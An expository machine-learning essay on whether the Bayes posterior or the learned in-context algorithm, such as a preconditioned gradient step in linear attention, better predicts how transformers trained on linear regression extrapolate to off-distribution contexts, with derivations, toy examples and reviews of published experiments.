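# Do learned in-context algorithms predict extrapolation better than the Bayes posterior?

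## In-context learning and the two ways to predict it

In-context learning means solving a task from examples in a model's input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a large language model given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" continues with "dog", although nobody retrained it to translate. With language, it is hard to tell whether the model has worked out a new task or recognised an old one, because nobody can write down the distribution of the training text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, therefore trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch on artificial tasks, mainly linear functions. Many later researchers have used variants of their set-up.

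Researchers describe these models in two ways. The first is that the model computes what a Bayesian statistician would compute if they knew exactly how the training tasks were generated. The second is that it runs a particular procedure, such as gradient descent, that gives good answers on the training tasks. Both descriptions can be true on ordinary inputs, but they can imply different outputs on inputs that were impossible or very rare in training, so anyone predicting the model's behavior there has to choose between them.

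### Meta-training on linear regression

Meta-training means training one model on many tasks, each drawn at random and shown through a few examples. For linear regression, one round goes like this. The experimenter draws a weight vector w of d numbers from a fixed distribution, the training prior. Next come the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and one more input x\*, the query. The labels follow from

yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ,

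where εᵢ is random noise with variance σ² (zero in some experiments). The model receives the labelled examples and the query as one input, the context, and returns a number as its guess for the query's label. It never receives w. A gradient step then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, and the next round starts with a new w. So there are two sets of weights to keep apart: the task's w, which changes every round, and the network's own parameters, which training changes slowly and which stay frozen afterwards.

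Garg and colleagues used 20 dimensions, drew the weight vector w and the inputs from a standard Gaussian, and added no noise. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps on 32 million different weight vectors. Its squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares is exact with 20 or more examples, so the model came close to the best possible result without reaching it. Memorizing the training vectors cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million would have left an error of about 0.2.

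### Why the best model computes the posterior prediction

Suppose a statistician knows the training prior p(w) and the noise level. After seeing the examples in a context C, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the updated probability of each possible task:

p(w | C) ∝ p(w) · p(y₁ | x₁, w) ⋯ p(yₙ | xₙ, w).

The Bayes posterior prediction is the average of all tasks' predictions, each weighted by this probability. For linear tasks the average simplifies to the posterior mean of w, multiplied by the query:

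ŷ = ∫ (w·x\*) p(w | C) dw = E[w | C]·x\*.

Nothing in the training loop mentions Bayes' rule, yet the loop rewards exactly this answer. To see why, fix one context and one query and let f be the model's answer. The true label y\* is still uncertain, because many values of w are compatible with the examples. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(y\* − f)² | C, x\*] = Var(y\* | C, x\*) + (E[y\* | C, x\*] − f)².

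The model cannot affect the first part. The second part is zero when f equals E[y\* | C, x\*] and positive otherwise. Because the noise averages to zero, that expectation is the posterior prediction. A model that makes this prediction on every context has the lowest possible average loss. The remaining error comes from the uncertainty that the examples leave about w. For a noiseless query label and inputs with identity covariance, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) equates this error, averaged over queries, with the trace of the posterior covariance.

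Many experiments ask for a probability distribution over the next symbol in place of a number, and score it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. The argument is just as short. Let ξ be the distribution of training sequences, averaged over tasks, and π the model's distribution. The model's excess loss over the best possible predictor is

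E[−log π] − E[−log ξ] = D(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0,

where the average runs over sequences from ξ and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero only when π = ξ, and the next-symbol probabilities of ξ are the posterior-weighted average over tasks. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give this derivation. The Bayesian reading of meta-training itself goes back at least to Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, who observed that meta-training turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into a regression problem.

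The result applies to the best possible model. A real model matches the posterior prediction only if its architecture can represent that prediction and training finds the right parameters. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls these two conditions realizability and convergence. Whether a given network meets them has to be tested experimentally.

### Three procedures, and what attention computes

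A regression problem also has textbook solutions that can be stated without a prior. Zhao (2026) describes the three most relevant here in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, and let y be the column of labels.

- Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples: ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With fewer examples than dimensions the inverse does not exist, and the usual convention is to take the shortest ŵ that fits.
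- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights: ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.
- One step of gradient descent from zero, on the loss ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n) with step size η, gives ŵ = (η/n)Xᵀy. The prediction for the query is then (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x\*), a sum of the labels in which each counts in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query.

Ridge regression has a Bayesian meaning. If the coordinates of w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

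−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²).

This is a Gaussian, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and ridge regression becomes OLS, so OLS is the right comparison for the noiseless tasks of Garg and colleagues.

The gradient step has no matrix inverse, so it doesn't correct for the size of the inputs or for correlations among them. In a long context of standard Gaussian inputs, XᵀX/n is close to the identity matrix, so little correction is needed. All three procedures then return nearly the same weights (for η = 1), so it would be hard to tell from a model's predictions alone which one it runs.

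Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one example to another. An attention layer starts with one vector per position in the context and multiplies each by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector is different from the query input x\*.) For each position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query vector with every key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position's output is the weighted average of the values. A full transformer alternates many such layers with small networks that act on each position separately.

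Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax, which makes the mathematics tractable. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write the context as a matrix E. Its columns are the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last column is (x\*, 0), with a zero in place of the missing label. The layer computes

E + W₁E · (EᵀW₂E)/n,

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and the model's answer is the entry in the bottom right corner, where the zero stood. This output is a polynomial of degree three in the entries of E, so one can write down on paper what a trained layer does. With suitable matrices, the corner entry is exactly the gradient-step sum above.

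### How closely trained models match the posterior

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the Bayesian claim on LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory state. They chose 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a coin whose bias changes after each episode of 20 tosses. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The team trained ten networks per task and compared each with the exact Bayesian solution over 500 episodes, using KL divergence for predictions and reward for bandits. The networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum.

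Mikulik and colleagues also compared the LSTM's memory state with the state of a Bayesian predictor, which for the coin needs only the number of heads and tails so far. They fitted a translation from the LSTM's state to the Bayesian predictor's, and the predictor, started from the translated state, reproduced the LSTM's outputs well. In the reverse direction, the outputs did not always agree. They think this is probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave different memory states. Low mismatch between states is weak evidence, because even untrained networks showed it on the bandit tasks. The agreement in behaviour is more solid, but it covers only recurrent networks on problems that a few numbers can summarise.

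*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests transformers on tasks with an exactly known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. In one task, the context reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols pair by pair, and the model must predict the next symbol's partner. The correct answer gives equal probability to each unused partner, so at step k its entropy, or uncertainty, is log₂(20 − k + 1) bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings. On 2,000 new ones, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters missed the correct entropy by 0.003 bits on average. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so the paper also reports the KL divergence from the exact posterior, which was 0.0008 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) for symbols not yet seen in the sequence.

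Their second task uses hidden Markov models, in which a system jumps at random among five unseen states and emits a symbol from each. Every sequence has its own jump and emission probabilities, which are given at the start of the context. On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, the transformer's entropy error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the model has a general recursive procedure, because the error grows smoothly, with no jump at step 20. They may be right, but the error is also nearly 400 times larger at 50 steps than at 20. Training a transformer of about this size also doesn't guarantee the precision seen at 20 steps, since another one, from their comparison of architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits.

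The fit was loosest for linear regression. With three dimensions, six examples and noise of variance 0.25, a transformer with 857,000 parameters came within 0.034 nats of the exact predictive distribution, compared with 0.22 nats for a network of the same size without attention. For comparison, shifting a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation produces a divergence of about 0.03 nats. The match is good, but the transformer could still be using a procedure that only approximates the posterior.

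As Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, agreement in predictions has a further weakness, because two different posteriors can have the same mean and so yield the same point predictions. They instead sample from the model's implicit posterior by letting the model continue the context. They supply random inputs, sample the labels from the model's output distribution, append them to the context, and fit OLS to the whole sequence. Each fitted vector is one posterior sample, or a sample from the implicit prior if the context starts empty. They applied this to a regression transformer whose training prior was a list of eight weight vectors. The prior samples matched the list. After eight examples from a task on the list, the posterior samples closely matched the exact posterior over the list. The mean of such a finite-list posterior is usually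 called dMMSE.

### Contexts outside the training distribution

Almost all of this agreement is on contexts like those seen in training. A context is off-prior if it has zero or negligible probability under the joint training distribution over tasks, inputs and length. The 50-step sequences of Agarwal and colleagues are off-prior because of their length alone. If training is noiseless, a context that shows the same input with two different labels is also off-prior, because no w could have produced it.

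Under task shift, the test task lies outside those seen in training, while the inputs keep their distribution. Garg and colleagues tested this by tripling the weight vectors. In 20 dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector has a length of around 4.5 and almost never reaches 13, so training had included no such task. With 40 examples, the model's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.028. Under covariate shift, the inputs have a new distribution and the tasks stay the same. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs instead, the error rose to 0.58, even though both changes triple the example labels and OLS is exact in both cases. After a smaller shift of either kind, most test contexts may still be ones that training could have produced.

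Aswadi and colleagues used their method to take a first look at the posterior under task shift, showing their model eight examples from a task drawn from the full Gaussian instead of from the list of eight tasks. The samples now matched neither the posterior over the list nor the posterior under the Gaussian prior. They do not know whether the model really differs from both posteriors on such contexts or the sampling method stops being valid there.

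A toy case shows how the Bayesian and algorithmic descriptions can agree on all the training data but differ outside it. Let w be a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, let the noise have variance 1, and let every training context contain one example, whose input x is either +1 or −1. The posterior mean of w is the ridge estimate with λ = 1, which is xy/(x² + 1), or xy/2 for these inputs. One gradient step from zero with step size ½ also gives xy/2, so the two procedures have the same training loss. For an example with x = 3 and y = 6, however, ridge regression estimates w as 18/10 = 1.8, while the gradient step estimates it as 9.

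Should we predict a model's behaviour on off-prior contexts by computing the Bayes posterior or by running the learned algorithm? To compute the posterior, we need to know only how the training tasks were generated, but to run the learned algorithm, we must first find out what the network does with its examples, which is usually much harder.

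## Why the posterior leaves behaviour outside the training distribution open

In the toy case, ridge regression and the gradient step had the same training loss because no training context contained an input of 3. Something similar can happen with any training prior and any network. Let P be the distribution of training contexts, f(C) the model's answer to a context C, and b(C) the Bayes posterior prediction. Averaging the earlier split of the squared error over all contexts gives

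average loss of f = E[(f(C) − b(C))²] + a remainder that does not depend on f,

where C is drawn from P. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the first term the Bayes gap.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on contexts drawn from P.
2. Apart from the fixed remainder, that loss is the Bayes gap, in which each context counts in proportion to its probability under P.
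3. Two models that differ only on contexts of probability zero therefore have the same loss. If they differ only on a set of contexts with total probability q, their losses differ by at most q times the largest squared distance between either model and b on that set.
4. So a model can reach the lowest possible loss with any answers at all on impossible contexts, and can come very close to it with badly wrong answers on very rare ones.

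The network's behaviour on contexts outside the training distribution depends on its architecture, starting parameters and optimiser, none of which appears in the training prior.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor can fail badly on a rare task with little effect on its average loss. Suppose a task always produces the same binary sequence, and some opening stretch of this sequence has probability q under the training distribution. An otherwise exact Bayesian predictor is changed so that, after that opening, it gives both symbols probability ½ for the next N symbols of the sequence. This adds at most qN bits to the average log loss. If q is one in a million and N is 1,000, the increase is at most 0.001 bits for the whole sequence. When tested on that task, however, the model predicts no better than chance for 1,000 symbols in a row.

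Because real training uses a finite sample, the training loss also leaves open what a network does on new contexts that P commonly produces. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that on a finite set of sequences, the log loss is lowest for a model that reproduces the frequencies in the set. Trained networks still match the posterior on ordinary new contexts, and much of that match is due to the architecture and the optimiser. A researcher can check the match there by drawing fresh contexts from P and measuring the gap between the network's predictions and the posterior's. A small gap is good evidence about further draws from P, but hardly any evidence about contexts that P practically never produces.

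### Impossible contexts, improbable contexts and shifted inputs

How much the posterior itself implies about an off-prior context depends on why the context is off-prior.

Some contexts have probability zero under every training task. Suppose w is a single number, training has no noise, and a context shows the input 1 twice, with the labels 2 and 4. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the labels, so here it gives 0/0 and the posterior is undefined. Ortega and colleagues add a requirement to their theory precisely to avoid conditioning on such pasts. It is tempting to rescue an answer by adding a little Gaussian noise and letting it shrink to nothing. If both labels have the same noise variance, the estimate of w tends to 3. If the second label has half the variance of the first, it tends to 10/3. Training had no noise at all, so it gives no ground for preferring one limit to the other.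 (When inputs are continuous, every exact context has probability zero. What counts then is whether P gives zero probability to a whole neighbourhood of the context.)

Other contexts are merely very improbable, and for them the posterior exists. Suppose there are two equally likely training tasks, w = −1 and w = +1, with noise variance 0.25 and ten examples per context, whose squared inputs average 1. At test time the labels come from w = 5. The nearest training task, w = 1, misses each label by 4xᵢ plus the noise. Leaving the noise aside, its log-likelihood is lower than that of w = 5 by

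(5 − 1)² × 10 / (2 × 0.25) = 320 nats.

Noise changes this figure by about 25 nats either way. A factor of e⁻³²⁰ is roughly 10⁻¹³⁹, so no feasible training run will contain such a context, and a wrong answer to it adds practically nothing to the loss.

The posterior nonetheless gives a confident answer. The task w = −1 fits worse than w = +1 by a further 400 nats, so nearly all the probability goes to w = +1, and the predicted label for a query of 1 is 1. Least squares gives about 5. Two models with indistinguishable training losses can give these two answers. For this pair of tasks, the posterior mean of w is tanh(s), where s = Σ xᵢyᵢ/0.25. In training, s lies near +40 or −40, with a standard deviation of about 6. For the test data it is near 200. The first model estimates w as tanh(s) everywhere. The second does so only when s is between −100 and 100, and beyond that range its estimate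 grows steadily in size, reaching 5 at s = 200. Training data almost never fall outside that range, because its limits are more than nine standard deviations from the typical values of s.

Trained networks can fail on improbable data even when the exact posterior is simple. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output a whole posterior distribution. The unknown was a vector of ten independent standard Gaussians, and the network received that vector plus standard Gaussian noise. For an observation of 2 in every coordinate, the exact posterior has mean 1 and variance ½ in each coordinate. For observations around this point, the network returned a distribution with almost no spread, and it also failed on more distant ones. About 3% of training observations lie at least as far from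 zero as this point, so its distance is not extreme, but hardly any of them have all ten coordinates this far from zero on the same side.

Mishra and colleagues then added a second loss that needs no true parameter values. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of prior times likelihood to posterior is the same for every parameter value, so they penalised variation in this ratio on 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. The posterior estimates became almost exact, even for observations beyond 3. The exact posterior minimises both losses, so the second loss did not change the target but only added weight where the ordinary loss had put very little. Although these networks are not in-context regressors, their training follows the same logic. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for such networks, also warns that on data unlike the simulations, their output can drift from the posterior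 towards something that reflects the training distribution and the network's inductive biases.

There is a stronger case for the posterior as the right prediction under covariate shift. The joint probability of a task and a context contains a factor p(xᵢ) for each input. If the inputs are drawn independently of the task, this factor is the same for every task w and cancels when the posterior is normalised. The posterior over w therefore depends on the inputs in the context but not on their distribution. Wakayama and Suzuki's formula for mixtures of several task families has the same property. A statistician who knows the training prior can apply the same ridge regression to tripled inputs.

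Even when the posterior makes a definite prediction, the network may not match it. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs, the posterior prediction was still exact, but the network's error rose to 0.58.

Even this definite prediction requires knowing the label rule at the new inputs. In the toy case, all training inputs were +1 or −1, where the rules y = wx + ε and y = wx³ + ε generate identical data. If y = 6 is then observed at x = 3, the posterior mean of w is 1.8 under the linear rule and 0.22 under the cubic rule. The training data fit both rules equally well, so only the experimenter's formula selects the linear one. Gaussian inputs remove this ambiguity in principle, because every region of inputs has some probability, but large inputs may be so rare that training never includes them.

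### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The argument so far supports the weak thesis that the posterior does not determine how the network extrapolates. Someone can know the training prior exactly, and know that the network matches the posterior on training contexts, yet be unable to deduce what it does on off-prior ones. A strong thesis adds that the learned in-context algorithm does determine this, meaning that the procedure researchers identify on ordinary contexts still describes the network's output on off-prior contexts.

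The weak thesis can be true while the strong thesis is false, because the algorithm need not fix the output when the posterior does not. In the toy case, a network could compute the gradient-step estimate xy/2 but be unable to return an estimate of w above 5 or below −5. On training contexts xy/2 has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the cap never applies and the network's output matches the gradient step exactly. For x = 3 and y = 6, the posterior mean is 1.8 and the gradient step gives 9, but the network returns 5, so neither predicts its output.

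Caps of this kind are plausible. The transformers in Wakayama and Suzuki's analysis clip their output to a fixed range, and a softmax attention layer can only output a weighted average of its values.

The underdetermination argument applies to algorithms as well as to posteriors. If the evidence that a network runs gradient descent consists of its behaviour on training contexts, then that evidence equally supports every procedure that agrees with gradient descent on those contexts. Looking inside the network can help, since its parameters fix what it does on every input. But predicting its output from a complete description of the parameters just means running the network. The strong thesis is interesting only for a short procedure, such as a few steps of gradient descent, and its proponents must show, for the network in question, that the procedure still describes the network's behaviour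 outside the range in which they found it.

The weak thesis also doesn't imply that the posterior predicts badly, since a network may follow it well beyond training. In the example episodes that Mikulik and colleagues plot, LSTMs trained on 20 steps still track the Bayesian solution at 30. A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that a network that departs from the posterior is following a different one, under another prior. That may be true, but the defender then gives up the claim that the training prior is all one needs to know.

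### How far the posterior's guarantee reaches

The posterior does constrain the network near the training distribution. If no context is more than K times as probable at test time as in training, the average of (f(C) − b(C))² at test time is at most K times its training value. If that average was tiny in training and K is 10, the network will still be close to the posterior on average.

Li and Teng prove a sharper result of this type for sequence prediction. Their theory starts from Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction with a prior over all computable data sources that favours those with short programs, but the theorem holds for any countable list of tasks. Let p be the training prior on the list, and let the model's total log loss exceed the lowest possible value by at most δ bits per sequence. Now draw the test tasks from another prior p′, with p′(ν) ≤ K·p(ν) for every task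 ν. The measure of error is the squared difference between the true and the predicted probabilities of the next symbol, summed over the sequence. On average over p′, the model's error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for p′ by at most

(ln 2) · (√(log₂ K) + √(Kδ))².

The log₂ K term comes from starting with the wrong prior, and an exact Bayesian predictor that started with the same prior would have it too. The Kδ term comes from the model's imperfection, magnified by the shift. On the training prior, K = 1 and only the imperfection remains, so the excess is at most (ln 2)δ.

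For δ = 0.01 the bound is about 3 when K is 10, about 28 when K is 1,000, and about 7,600 when K is a million. The squared error at one position cannot exceed 2, so the last bound is uninformative for any sequence shorter than about 3,800 symbols. If the test uses a single task, K is one divided by that task's prior probability. Li and Teng show with their rare-opening construction that a penalty of order δ/p(ν) is unavoidable in the worst case. In the example with w = ±1, suppose training had also included w = 5 with probability one in a million. The exact posterior would concentrate on that task at once, because 320 nats of evidence outweigh the 14 nats of prior disadvantage, but the network's gap on it could be up to a million times its average gap.

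The theorem covers changes in how often known tasks occur. It doesn't cover a task with zero prior probability, for which no finite K exists, or sequences longer than those in training, which Li and Teng leave as an open problem. It also doesn't cover covariate shift in general, because a task in their set-up generates the entire sequence, including any inputs in it, so a new input distribution makes a new task. And since the bound is an average, it doesn't constrain predictions on individual rare contexts, even when K is small.

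A related result limits the average squared ratio between test and training probabilities (a "χ² ball" around the prior) instead of capping the largest ratio. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) summarises it as showing that training on a prior that mixes functions of different smoothness gives the best possible error rates for every test distribution in the ball.

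The tests by Garg and colleagues lie far outside bounds of this sort. A typical vector from the tripled 20-dimensional Gaussian has a density about e⁵⁸ times higher under that distribution than under the original. This factor applies once when the task vector is tripled, but once for every input in the context when the inputs are tripled. The network's error was also larger for tripled inputs than for tripled tasks, though two measurements are too few to establish a rule.

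For covariate shift with unchanged noise, Wakayama and Suzuki have a theorem that uses smoothness in place of probability ratios. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move contexts to turn the training distribution into the test distribution. If a small change in the context can change neither the network's output nor the posterior prediction by much, then the Bayes gap can't change by much either. In the simplest case the change is at most

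2B(L + Λ) × (Wasserstein distance),

where L and Λ limit how fast the posterior prediction and the network's output can vary, and B is the sum of the largest values that the network and the task functions can take. This bound still applies when training gave the test inputs zero probability, which no bound on probability ratios can do.

The theorem also requires bounded inputs, bounded task functions and a known limit on how steep the network is. The gap can never exceed B², so the theorem adds no information once the distance passes B/(2(L + Λ)), which is 0.5 when B = 10 and L + Λ = 10. A network that matched the posterior in training will therefore stay near it for small shifts in bounded inputs, but a steep network may diverge from it quickly.

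A task outside the training prior can still produce contexts that are plausible under that prior, so the posterior can still predict well on some new tasks. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) study a problem in which each of n hidden rates comes from an unknown distribution G on a bounded interval, and the model must estimate the rates from one Poisson count each. Their training prior generates only distributions concentrated on a few random points, so a smooth G has prior probability zero. They prove that the exact posterior estimate under this prior nevertheless does almost as well as possible for every G on the interval. A suitable distribution on a few points produces counts much like those from a smooth G, so the contexts are not improbable under the prior. As the counts accumulate, the posterior concentrates on distributions that produce similar counts to G.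 The guarantee applies to a transformer only if it approximates the posterior estimate well, which Cannella and colleagues assume in the proof and test numerically.

Their result on longer contexts is different. The posterior weight of a candidate G after n counts depends on n times the average log-likelihood per count. Their transformer has no information about position, and its attention takes averages, so its output depends on the proportions of the different counts, not their number. An ideal network of this kind, trained only at length n, keeps the factor n when the context gets longer. If it is trained at 512 counts, it gives a context of 2,048 the weight of 512, as if each count were a quarter of an observation. Statisticians call this a fractional posterior, whereas the ordinary posterior would give all 2,048 counts full weight. The fractional posterior implies that accuracy stops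 improving on contexts much longer than those in training. In the experiments, the trained transformer's output on longer contexts was close to the fractional posterior. Cannella and colleagues needed the training prior and one symmetry of the architecture to predict this, but not the algorithm that the transformer runs.

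## One layer of linear attention, where the algorithm is known exactly

The strong thesis is easiest to test on a single layer of linear self-attention, because theorists have worked out exactly which parameters minimise its training loss.

### Weights that turn attention into a gradient step

The basic construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The key and query matrices copy the input part of each column of the context matrix and drop the label, so the attention score between example i and the query is the dot product xᵢ·x\*. The value matrix does the opposite: it keeps the label, multiplied by the step size η, and drops the input. The layer multiplies each value by its score, averages over the n examples, and adds the result to the zero in the query's label slot:

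0 + (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x\*).

This is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. In the earlier notation, W₂ is the identity on the inputs and zero elsewhere, and W₁ is zero except for η in its bottom right corner.

The match is exact for every context, including off-prior ones, because the gradient of the squared error at w = 0 is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and linear attention computes sums of products like this. The construction also allows a nonzero starting guess w₀, in which case the value matrix returns the current error on each example, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ, instead of −yᵢ. The layer updates the examples' labels as well as the query's slot. It replaces each label with the residual left after the step, so a deeper stack can take further steps.

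The parameters are not unique, because doubling one matrix product and halving the other gives the same function. Anyone comparing a trained layer with the construction therefore has to correct for scale first.

### Why training ends at a gradient step

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find others, since a linear attention layer can compute more than a gradient step. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer's full prediction, which can use the sum of squared labels, Σ yᵢ², and the label-free sum Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, as well as Σ yᵢxᵢ.

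A symmetry argument rules out the extra terms. Suppose that w and −w are equally likely in training and that the noise is symmetric too. Every context then has an equally likely mirror image with the same inputs and all the labels reversed, and the correct answer for the mirror image is also reversed. A term built from squared labels, or from no labels, has the same value in both contexts. It therefore can't help on average, and only adds to the squared error. With those terms gone, the layer's prediction is

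ŷ = x\*ᵀ A · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

for some matrix A. If A is η times the identity, this is the plain gradient step. Otherwise it is a preconditioned step, and A is the preconditioner.

Finding the best A is a least-squares problem with a closed solution. Let the inputs be Gaussian with covariance H, let the coordinates of w be independent with mean zero and variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ². Then

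A = [(1 + 1/n) H + ((tr H + σ²/τ²)/n) I]⁻¹,

where tr H is the sum of the input variances. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved for noiseless labels that a layer with this preconditioner is a global minimum of the training loss. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, derived the version with noise, for a layer that they restrict to preconditioned steps from the start.

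As training contexts get longer, A approaches H⁻¹, which corrects for the size and correlation of the inputs, while in shorter ones the second term matters more and shrinks the prediction. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regulariser whose strength adapts to the number of examples. But A is fixed after training, so the covariance, number of examples and noise level in its formula keep their training values even when the test context differs. This causes most of the layer's failures under distribution shift.

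The same solution can be reached from the Bayesian side. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied standard Gaussian inputs and tasks with noisy labels. They proved that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge solution, which is the posterior mean. So training does push the layer towards the posterior. The layer can't get there, because ridge regression inverts the matrix XᵀX + σ²I, and no polynomial of such low degree computes an inverse. It ends at the closest point it can reach, which is one gradient step with step size

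η = n · E[ŵ·Xᵀy] / E[‖Xᵀy‖²],

where ŵ is the ridge solution. This is the coefficient one would get by regressing the posterior mean on the gradient.

This solution depends very little on the training prior. Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear tasks with random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights in their first and last layers. If neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the sign of the function changes the distribution of functions, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, possibly with a different step size. A layer trained on random neural networks would therefore differ from one trained on linear functions only in its step size, even though Bayesian predictions for the two kinds of function would be quite different.

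This loss is not convex in the layer's parameters, so training could get stuck before reaching the global minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that training does reach it in the idealised case of infinitely small gradient steps, unlimited tasks and small starting weights of a particular form. Wu and colleagues bounded the number of tasks that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs to train a simplified version of the layer. That number is on the order of d² in the worst case, and far smaller when a few input directions account for most of the variance.

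### Trained layers outside their training range

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the proofs' prediction for trained layers. Each task had ten noise-free examples, with ten-dimensional inputs whose coordinates were uniform between −1 and 1, and task weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. For comparison, they built a layer with the gradient-step weights and chose its one free number, η, by searching for the lowest loss on 10,000 training tasks.

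On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained and constructed layers agreed almost perfectly, both in their predictions and in the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query, which is the weight vector each layer has implicitly fitted. Other procedures could match on the same contexts, so the layers' weights were compared as well. After the trained matrices were corrected with a single scale factor, they looked the same as the constructed ones when plotted, and averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss as both originals.

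They then moved the test data away from the training range, either drawing the inputs from −α to α or multiplying the task weights by α. The trained layer and gradient descent had the same loss under both changes, and that loss rose quickly outside the training range.

A short calculation shows how large the deterioration should be. Let a be the share of the label variance that the best gradient step explains in training. If the inputs are then multiplied by α, the error as a share of the new label variance is

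(1 − a) + a(α² − 1)².

For the inputs of von Oswald and colleagues, a is about 0.505 and the step size is about 1.5. One step therefore leaves about half of the variance unexplained even at α = 1. At α = ½ it leaves 78%, and at α = 2 the error is five times the variance, so always predicting zero would be much better. Multiplying the task weights by α has a milder effect because the prediction is proportional to the labels. The error grows as α² but stays at about half of the label variance.

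The posterior prediction has no error in any of these cases, because ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions determine w exactly, whatever the size of w or the scale of the inputs. On rescaled data, the gradient step therefore correctly predicted a large failure, while the posterior predicted no error. The test was fair because von Oswald and colleagues had fixed η on the training distribution and did not adjust it for α.

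The trained layer also matched gradient descent when the inputs came from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions instead of the uniform one. The two still behaved alike when the update was applied repeatedly, although training had used it only once. At full strength, repeated updates made both diverge. With each update reduced to three quarters of its size, the loss of both fell steadily over 50 repetitions.

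### Which shifts the layer tolerates

Zhang and colleagues worked out the effect of several shifts from the formula. With a long training context, the preconditioner is close to H⁻¹, so for noiseless linear labels and m test examples the prediction is approximately

x\*ᵀ H⁻¹ (XᵀX/m) w.

If the test inputs also have covariance H, then XᵀX/m approaches H, the two matrices cancel, and the prediction approaches the correct answer x\*·w. This holds for any w, so the layer tolerates task vectors of any length. It also tolerates noise that was absent in training. If the labels are not linear in the inputs, its prediction approaches that of the best linear fit.

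The algorithm also works when the query comes from a different distribution, provided there are enough examples. With few examples and standard Gaussian inputs, the layer predicts zero for a query at right angles to all of them. The posterior under a Gaussian prior also predicts zero, because the examples contain no information about that direction.

By contrast, if the example inputs are all c times larger, XᵀX/m approaches c²H and the prediction is c² times the correct answer, so tripling the inputs makes the prediction nine times too large. Least squares and the posterior are unaffected because both use the actual XᵀX of the test context.

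The one-layer formula doesn't apply to larger networks. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs, with 20 dimensions and 40 noiseless examples, the error of their 12-layer transformer stayed below the variance of the labels. The best single layer would have an error about 42 times that variance.

Varying the input covariance during training can't fix the problem, because the architecture has room for only one preconditioner. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the case where each input variance is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, separately for every context. The layer again reaches a global minimum, but with unlimited examples that minimum is A = I/3, and the average prediction is a third of the correct answer. A coordinate gets the right weight only if its variance is 3. Even on contexts from its own training distribution, this layer leaves a third of the label variance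 unexplained.

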